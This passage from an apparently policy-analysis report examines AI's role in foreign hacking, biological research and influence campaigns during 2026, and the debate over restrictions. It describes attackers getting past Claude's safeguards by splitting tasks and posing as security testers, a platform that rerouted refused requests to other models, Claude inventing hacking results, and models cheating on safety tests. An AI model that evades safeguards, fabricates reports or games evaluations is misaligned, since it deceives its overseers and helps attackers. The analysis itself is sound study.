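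These majorities are too small for Democrats to enact laws alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members if everyone voted. Sponsors may have a better chance if they attach testing or reporting rules to the next defense bill, which Trump would find harder to reject.

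Democrats also have to agree among themselves. The Associated Press found no consensus among them in early December on which ideas should go into a final bill, on state laws, or on whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

As soon as committees organise, they can with a majority vote subpoena a developer's test results and security records and question its executives under oath. That would give Congress some of the information these bills were meant to provide, though usually after the model was on sale.

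## The view that the threat is overstated or that security agencies are the wrong answer

Supporters of planning orders, voluntary cooperation and binding duties disagree about methods, but nearly all believe that foreign states will gain a great deal from advanced AI and that security agencies should help stop them. Plenty of security professionals, computer scientists and civil libertarians doubt part of this. Some think the press exaggerates how much AI helps attackers. Others accept the danger but would rather make hospitals, networks and laboratories harder to attack than try to keep models and findings out of foreign hands. Civil libertarians worry about what governments and companies will do in the name of a foreign threat. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other two, and evidence against one often doesn't weaken the others.

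### Doubts that AI gives attackers much

Getting into a network is an early step in a spying operation. The service still has to pick a worthwhile target, stay unnoticed for months and find people who can use what it steals. A line quoted in the newsletter of a security commentator known as the grugq (2026) describes hackers' work as an organised process with a bureaucratic structure and a strategy. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the physical limits on weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. AI may make it easier to learn about biological weapons, they write, but an attacker must still obtain materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how.

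Defenders can use the same tools. A software company can run a model over its own code before release and fix a flaw once for every customer, while an attacker needs a flaw that is still unfixed. Much of this work was already automated before language models arrived. The researcher lcamtuf told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that automated tools probably account for 80 or 90 percent of the flaws found and fixed in web browsers, though he thinks language models are a real shift. The grugq recalled in May that older hacking tools such as SATAN and Metasploit also set off predictions of catastrophe.

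#### The argument over Mythos

Critics raised these doubts publicly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that the Commerce Department restricted in June. Anthropic called it "a watershed moment for security" and reported that the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Within a week, many experts were unconvinced. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026) collected several of their objections. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry attack, pointed out that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with about 0.1 percent of the market. He added that, by the company's own admission, nobody could exploit the flaw. The security blog Flying Penguin examined Anthropic's 244-page technical report, in which Mythos turned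 flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks 72.4 percent of the time. When the blog left out two unusual flaws, the rate fell to about 4 percent. The security firm AISLE reproduced one of the model's celebrated finds with eight open-weight models, one of them very small and cheap.

Early counts of real flaws were also low. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that the company VulnCheck could tie only one entry in the public catalogue of software flaws directly to Project Glasswing.

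These points make the announcement less impressive, but they do less to show that the danger is small. A cost of $20,000 might deter a petty criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. An attacker needs only one working flaw, so two are enough, even if they are unusual. AISLE knew there was a flaw to find, which made its search much easier. If small, free models really can find such flaws unaided, foreign hackers already have the ability, which would weaken the case for restricting Mythos but give more reason to worry about hackers.

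Practitioners who had more time with the evidence made a milder and more convincing case. Vicens interviewed several of them for Reuters in May for *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought governments had reacted without knowing how its abilities would carry over to real attacks. An unnamed researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the difficulty was confirming them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. The researcher also found that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so less skilled people could use it.

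That bottleneck weakens the argument that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, attackers benefit first, because they don't have to fix anything. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Parsing Agentic Offensive Security's Existential Threat*, the security entrepreneur Ari Herbert-Voss told the Black Hat Asia conference that the time from discovering a bug to having a working attack fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. Herbert-Voss still rejects predictions of doom and thinks human experts remain essential.

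Events since April have mostly gone against the strongest sceptics. In May, according to Resilient Cyber, Google confirmed the first documented case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw. In June, the US government confirmed that testers using Mythos had found flaws in its secret systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*). In October, someone leaked a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, a day before the fix was ready. Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #191*, called it probably the worst day in cybersecurity history so far. The leak shows how much the defenders' advantage depends on having a fix before the flaw becomes public, regardless of who or what finds it.

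Hutchins argued more persuasively that defenders can spend billions on models to check their software, while criminals can't come close. But China can spend on that scale, and a foreign intelligence service also has the targets, analysts and patience that a small gang lacks. Its main shortage may be of skilled hackers, and AI can do part of their work. The limits that sceptics describe therefore protect the United States more from small groups than from the states that most worry its planners.

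The sceptics' case would be weaker if a small group without state backing used AI to run an operation that only intelligence services had managed before. It would also be weaker if, over a sustained period, attackers exploited new flaws faster than even well-funded companies could close them.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case for relying on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They began in April 2025 with the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades because organisations took a long time to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It doesn't mean harmless either, and in their 2026 essay they accept that an attacker can do damage without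 waiting for any organisation to adapt.

Their argument about misuse starts from how little information a model has about the purpose of a request. A foreign spy might ask an American model for the same kind of persuasive email that a marketing department would. The list of targets and the plan to use their stolen passwords exist only in the spy's own software, so the model must either refuse many honest customers or help some spies. An email filter or a wary employee sees the message later, when its purpose is easier to see. These defences also work if the spy used a Chinese model or wrote the email by hand.

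Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can keep powerful AI scarce, a policy they call nonproliferation. Limits on nuclear weapons have partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and to hide. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect capable states to catch up within months. Events involving Mythos, a restricted model, give their view some support. Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had got into the model through a contractor, according to Resilient Cyber. Soon afterwards, the security company XBOW showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, available to any ChatGPT subscriber, could hack about as well as Mythos (Resilient Cyber).

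#### How drastic is too drastic

Their 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI might not be normal. Thompson thought governments might need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market, because new models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't foresee.

The Knight Institute essay offers three tests for how extraordinary a measure is:

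- whether it restricts people because of a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a milder remedy exists;
- whether the burden falls on someone other than the person who would do the harm;
- whether officials bypass the normal process of making law.

A measure can fail one test and still be justified, but each failure means it needs stronger evidence. The authors consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. They think the testing could be useful if it gives defenders time to prepare. The essay predates the Commerce Department's June order against Mythos and Fable. That order did badly on all three tests because the department acted by letter, based on a harm it feared, and the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers.

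Narayanan and Kapoor would use the effort saved on restrictions to have friendly experts probe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices with AI, so that the owners could fix the flaws they found. They would also extend payments for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. In biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI to expose gaps. They also support early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. People who want planning orders or binding duties could accept many of these measures.

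The government has begun some of this work. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that by late November the United States had a national policy on screening orders for genetic material. His *AI #197* reports that in December federal security agencies and eight large companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. That week the NSA both supported this move and wanted two companies to pause their own cryptography research.

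#### What resilience can't do

Speed is the main difficulty with resilience. A big software company may fix a flaw in days, but a rural hospital may run equipment that its maker no longer supports. Some organisations also crashed their own systems in November by patching them in a hurry, according to Zvi in *AI #195*. Resilience needs many agencies, legislatures and businesses to act, whereas a single official with the power to impose a restriction can do so alone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this kind of coordination, and that this weakness partly explains the appeal of drastic measures.

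The security entrepreneur Zack Korman told Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, that he expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn and respond. That is a reasonable hope for hacking, but biology is harder still because a contagious pathogen might allow only one chance. Screening DNA orders would also do little against a state that can make its own DNA, though it could stop a small group that the state merely shelters.

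A supporter of testing or licensing could therefore agree with most of the programme and still want a delay before each dangerous release, to give hospitals and utilities time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to a short, voluntary delay. They disagree with Senator Romney's bill, which would let the government ban a release, and with any attempt to outlaw open-weight models.

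Their position would look much weaker if foreign rivals took years instead of months to match a restricted ability, because a delay that long would be valuable. It would also look weaker if Congress funded better defences at hospitals and utilities and successful attacks on them still kept rising.

### Which of the 2025 forecasts have failed

Progress in 2026 has overtaken some of the predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few intellectual tasks the way it has in chess. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The month before, the eminent mathematician Terence Tao had expected no solution before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The best models now also beat most people at finding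 software flaws.

The essay also said that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, which is no longer true. It said that advances in finding software flaws automatically tend to favour defenders, but a year later its authors conceded that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance". It also assumed that companies would catch badly behaved systems in minor jobs long before giving them important ones. The break-ins that four leading developers disclosed in 2026 make that harder to believe.

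Other parts of this view have held up better. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described an experiment in which its two authors and their colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the paper on the experiment, reports that the agents did all the engineering without human help but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and that both spent less than half of their budget for using the models. The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. The experiment covered only two cases, the reviewers knew that AI had done the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

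Narayanan and Kapoor explain such failures by the difference between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones. The Riemann proof fits this pattern because a computer could check every line. But the distinction also gives network defenders reason to worry. An attacker finds out at once whether an attack on a computer worked, so hacking belongs with the tasks at which AI improves fastest. A biological weapon design takes longer to check because someone has to run the experiments.

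Two narrower predictions are harder to judge. One is that AI is unlikely to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and the other is that it is unlikely to do much better at persuading people to act against their own interests. We can infer little about either from AI's success in mathematics. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* points out that people, unlike prime numbers, may change their behaviour as soon as they hear a prediction about them. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, foreign influence campaigns will become a much more serious danger.

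In a July keynote, Narayanan still called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself (AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026)). A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the advice on resilience doesn't depend on slow progress, because hospitals and power companies would need better defences sooner if AI improved faster than expected.

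### Secrecy, surveillance and the arms race

Flying Penguin could dispute Anthropic's 72.4 percent figure because Anthropic had published the details. Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's classified tests. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and officials have not made the voluntary testing framework public. If officials restrict a model because of a secret result, the developer, its customers and perhaps a court will have to trust the government's judgment that the model is dangerous.

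Public evidence can still be poor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was vague and lacked the measurements needed to verify it, according to Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*. But because the announcement was public, Khlaaf could criticize it openly and others could join in.

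Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions based on secret evidence are hard to justify by that standard, even when the evidence is right, because the people restricted never get the chance to be persuaded by it.

They cite the history of encryption as a warning. American officials once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed built-in government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of these restrictions, and encryption came to protect online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, American networks would probably have been easier for foreign spies to break into.

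#### Watching the users

Well-meant efforts to stop misuse could increase surveillance. A model can judge whether a request is malicious only if it knows something about the person asking. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a chatbot that reads a user's web search history to guess at their intentions. A company that collected such records would become a target for thieves, and intelligence agencies might want the records too. The sharing schemes now before Congress would put the NSA in regular contact with AI companies. S. 4615 mainly covers intelligence flowing from the agency to the companies, but its definition of threat information also includes what vendors observe. An American who writes in Mandarin about network security could end up in a report about foreign hackers.

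Congress could reduce this risk by limiting what companies share with agencies and how long agencies keep it. In the 1990s, it narrowed a bill that would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered people who knowingly helped with a crime, according to the Knight Institute essay.

#### Who benefits from a foreign threat

A company that presents itself as a national asset may find it easier to avoid ordinary law. Trump has cited the American lead in AI as a reason to resist new rules, and Representative Latta's amendment would relax antitrust law for AI companies. Talking to Hedges in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the historian Jill Lepore warned against letting technology companies run such a risky technology without public oversight. Flying Penguin also saw self-interest in Project Glasswing. It accused Anthropic, which was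 preparing to sell shares, of regulatory capture disguised as restraint.

Ordinary law can require AI developers to disclose information to the public, whereas the NSA's partnerships give information to the agency. The Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes an example that isn't about foreign misuse. The institute is trying to persuade a federal appeals court to uphold a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The developer xAI wants the court to block the law.

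The arms-race objection is that each country's preparations alarm the other. If the Pentagon planned a secret project to build AGI, as Representative Harrigan's amendment contemplated, Chinese officials would have a good reason to start or enlarge their own. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were not very worried about competition between countries, because they thought a country with lax safety rules mostly harms itself, as with nuclear power. They saw no sign of governments accepting such harm to win, though a year later Trump postponed his testing order for fear of losing the American lead. Their analysis also excluded military AI and cyberattacks on other countries, so it doesn't cover foreign misuse.

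Officials have good answers to some of these criticisms. They can hardly publish a list of unfixed flaws in secret government systems, and intelligence committees in Congress can see information the public can't. China was building advanced AI before anyone proposed an American project and would probably continue without one. Zvi, who often criticises the AI companies, thinks some future discoveries could be terrifying if American firms with closed models did not have a large lead. But none of this requires permanent secrecy, because the NSA could publish its methods immediately and its results after companies had fixed the flaws.

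The complaint about secrecy would be much weaker if the government later released its test results and outside experts found them sound, or if an independent review showed that agencies had used companies' reports only against foreign attackers. The best test of the objection about an arms race would be a real American slowdown. If Chinese laboratories used it to pull ahead, that objection would be seriously weakened.

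## How much advanced AI has added to foreign attacks

A foreign spy service that uses AI to steal email might well have stolen it without AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference between what an operation achieves with AI and what the same people would have achieved using only other tools. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because no service runs the same operation both ways. The best available evidence comes from misuse that AI companies catch on their own systems, and the next best comes from tests of what models can do. This evidence is much better for hacking than for biological weapons, and it has changed a good deal since 2025.

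### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered hackers using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into networks. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful". Over ten days, the company traced the campaign, closed accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities.

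A person chose each target. The group's own software then divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which had enough information to identify the overall attack. The hackers also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked on a job for one to four hours, and people spent two to ten minutes on it.

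Anthropic estimates from the number and pace of the requests that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This measures the AI's share of the labour, not how much uplift it gave the group. The group mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, and a state with enough trained staff could probably have run the same attacks by hand, though it would have needed more people or more time.

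Claude worked fast, but it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had an unusually close view of the part of the campaign that ran through Claude, but it could not see whether the group also used other models. It found signs that the hackers passed their access to other teams after the first break-in, but it could not follow what those teams did. It named none of the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check how many attacks succeeded.

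### What the companies caught in 2026

A year later, this way of working was no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes state spies, criminals and a lone activist who ran teams of AI agents in much the same way. Some used free software that anyone can download.

The most serious state case involved Russian-speaking hackers whom Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. They also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach the guests. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described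 the hotel technique in July, so that part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

The same hackers used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected their malicious software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by identifying their tools, because a group then had to spend time and money building new ones. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back onto the defenders, "at least in theory". This seems the most important change for network defence in the 2026 reports, because the attackers' extra speed weakens a protection that many organisations rely on.

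A second group, of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. One of its automated processes examined network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group scouted foreign governments but did most of its hands-on work against victims inside China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that the public documents the group collected matched state intelligence priorities. That match does not prove that the state directed the operation.

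The lone activist, a French speaker, targeted European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets, then built a search engine for looking up, by name, people connected with a political movement.

The sceptics' case would be weaker if a small group matched an intelligence service, and this activist came close to doing so. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But political parties and campaign websites are fairly easy targets, and criminals were stealing databases of this kind long before language models existed.

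Anthropic concluded that AI mainly reduced the labour involved in the attacks. The attackers still got in through familiar means such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. In several of the worst break-ins a person directed every step, so the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to the damage.

#### Typical misuse

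Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most striking. Its study of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of ordinary cases. Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5 percent used it to help move around inside a network they had already entered, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Anthropic concluded that the ability to coordinate many tools and agents, rather than technical skill, now separates dangerous users from the rest.

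Google's researchers see misuse of the company's Gemini models, but they also draw on break-ins that its Mandiant staff investigate for clients, whatever tools the attackers used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the case that sceptics had to account for that spring, in which criminals used AI on a previously unknown flaw. The case is a little less alarming because Google may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit in a planned mass attack, and because the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, but it inferred from the code's textbook style and an apparently made-up severity score that they had used some AI model.

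Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese and North Korean state hackers using AI to work on software flaws. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check attack code. Google judged that managing such a large collection of attacks would have been impractical without AI.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who were mostly fitting AI into their existing routines. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise reported that, in the last quarter of that year, attackers used AI to become more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By summer 2026, some groups had built their whole routine around AI.

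#### Surveillance and weapons work

Governments have also used commercial models for the office work of spying. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that individual officials and contractors could now automate work that once took teams of analysts. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), he described the effect as cheaper and more efficient surveillance of the same people that governments already targeted. Automation could still let authorities watch dissidents they had previously been too busy to monitor.

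Conventional weapons work looks similar. Anthropic banned a user in China who led a three-person team and compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons from public sources, including a 23-page report for senior officials. Another user, who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, had Claude handle price lists, supplier searches and correspondence, partly to evade European export controls. A competent clerk could have done most of this work, and the scheme was hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary commerce.

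#### What the companies missed

AI companies cannot monitor how a model is used when it runs on someone else's computer. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers point out that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so the cases that companies catch probably overrepresent careless or hurried attackers. Some attackers also hide among legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and mixed their own traffic with the customers' traffic.

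These reports also do not show how fast misuse is growing. A company may catch more cases because it faces more attackers or because it has become better at detecting them.

Anthropic found misuse of its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but only one case, involving distillation, on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Supporters of safeguards can reasonably take this as a sign that the stronger models' extra filters and restricted access work. Sceptics can reasonably answer that foreign hackers did all this damage without the best models, so limits on those models would not have prevented it.

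### Tests of hacking ability

Tests measure what a model could do for anyone with access to it, including people companies never catch. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growing to nearly six times the length each year. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A newer version of Mythos has since completed all of the institute's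 simulated attacks. Nobody yet knows whether these results reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

One of the simulations is a 32-step attack on an imitation company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks of this sort. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's full attacks, so models from more than one company had this ability.

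The tests may overstate what models could do in a real attack in some ways and understate it in others. The simulated networks have no staff defending them, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty (AISI). A foreign ministry should be much harder to break into, though a rural hospital or small town government may not be. But testers also limit how much computing a model can use on each task. AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit, which a foreign intelligence service could afford.

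The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute checked took shortcuts or prohibited actions to find the hidden text. This cheating makes a score unreliable as a measure of the intended skill, though an attacker would care little how the model got in.

In 2026, four developers disclosed accidental break-ins that provide better evidence that these abilities carry over to real networks. No foreign attacker was involved, and the victims had real defences of some kind.

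#### Models that attackers can run themselves

Tests of open-weight models are the most useful for judging unseen misuse. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June, could hack about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. So by summer, hackers who had lost their Claude accounts could download a model roughly as capable as those many of them had been using.

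The lag varies by model and skill. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI judged in April that DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American leaders in overall ability. For hacking, the British institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

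The latest joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 of 41 separate tasks on turning flaws into working attacks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

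Despite this wide gap, Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and a patient attacker can make that many attempts. The British institute warned that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute also cautioned that we can't predict from the past lag how soon open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

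### What Mythos did to classified systems

The most quoted evidence about AI and hacking is Senator Warner's remark at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing and was glad that a careful company had built the model. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the quote, in which Warner added "thank God it was Anthropic".

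Within days, social media users were sharing the remark without its context, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Some presented it as an NSA announcement that an AI had broken into the agency. The NSA had made no announcement and later declined to comment.

A US official then gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together on highly secure government systems, and that it had found certain flaws within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

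The two versions differ greatly, because finding a flaw is an early step in breaking into a system. If the official is right, the test showed that Mythos can search for flaws very quickly, which fits everything else known about it, but not whether it could have used them to get in. Virtual Uncle suggests that the testers used replicas of the classified networks, which is plausible, but neither Warner nor the official said so. Nobody has published how many systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were or what access the model had at the start. The starting access is important because a model that begins inside a classified network has already passed the barrier that matters most to a foreign hacker.

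It is also unclear how much of this ability was unique to Mythos. More than 100 security specialists told the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks", AP reported. The specialists wanted the restriction on the models lifted, which gave them a reason to say this. The British tests partly support their view, since GPT-5.5 soon completed a full simulated attack too.

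### Biological work

Researchers usually measure uplift in biology with a controlled trial. They give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same laboratory or planning tasks, and compare the results. Such trials help assess whether AI could make an amateur dangerous, but they are of very little use for assessing a state programme, which already employs virologists and has secure laboratories. AI would help a state by making its experts faster or leading them to something they would have missed.

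Anthropic reports that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer say this of its current models because the evidence is uncertain, so it released Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions.

In September 2026, Anthropic published five real cases in which working scientists had used its AI for research that could have served medicine as well as weapons. It believes no AI company had published such cases before. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and several had state funding. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

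The help they got varied a great deal:

- One researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company's filters had blocked such work on its better models, so the researcher used weak ones, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
- In another case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design.
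- Two scientists used Claude in redesigning or cataloguing toxins and venoms. The filters let most of this through because Anthropic had built them to keep known weapons from novices.

The grant application that took an hour with AI is the best evidence that AI can now do part of an expert's thinking. But an application only proposes experiments, and scientists could presumably have written it themselves in a few weeks.

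The remaining case is more informative about safeguards. Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to American models. When Claude refused a question, the platform's developer rerouted it to a competitor's model. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

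Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. All of this shows that state-linked scientists want American models badly enough to disguise themselves, but Anthropic does not take it as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The company did not find that a state in any of the five cases had gained a weapon, or even a laboratory result, that it could not have reached without AI.

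### Influence campaigns and their audiences

AI has made propaganda very cheap to produce. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Anthropic found no government behind the agency, which seems to have taken whatever side its clients paid for. Few real people appear to have read the articles.

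Investigators rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from one (content that stays in a single community on one platform) to six. Anthropic gave the French network a two. Most of the nine operations the company described in September drew little or no genuine engagement, though it stopped some before they could build an audience.

The successful operations already had an audience. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic scored a four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, had set up that station in 2017, years before chatbots could write scripts.

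OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who had ChatGPT write seven short posts from a single prompt. Six appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all the posts at once, the difference in followers probably explains most of the difference in views.

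Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly concluded in May that none of the attempts to use Gemini had produced a breakthrough. Russian, Iranian, Chinese and Saudi users were using AI to make satire, articles and printed posters, and a pro-Russian campaign had apparently imitated real journalists' voices.

#### A campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In October 2025 a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

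The user's other reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned of this effort only because one official wanted help writing the reports. Such misuse normally leaves no trace with an American company, and this chance discovery is the best view of it so far.

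The campaign against Takaichi did badly. OpenAI's investigators found videos with no more than four views and a cartoon with 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The investigators probably missed part of the campaign, but nothing they found suggests that it had a significant effect.

Reach is the wrong measure for some of these operations, because they can do serious harm even if they reach only one person. The same Chinese reports described forged documents, threats to dissidents' families and officials who posed as Americans to frighten critics. Anthropic found a case in which someone copied an Iranian activist's account and used it to talk with his contacts inside Iran. The Breakout Scale also does not show whether the people who saw a post believed it.

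### Where AI has added speed, ability or neither

| Misuse | Speed and scale | New ability | Unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
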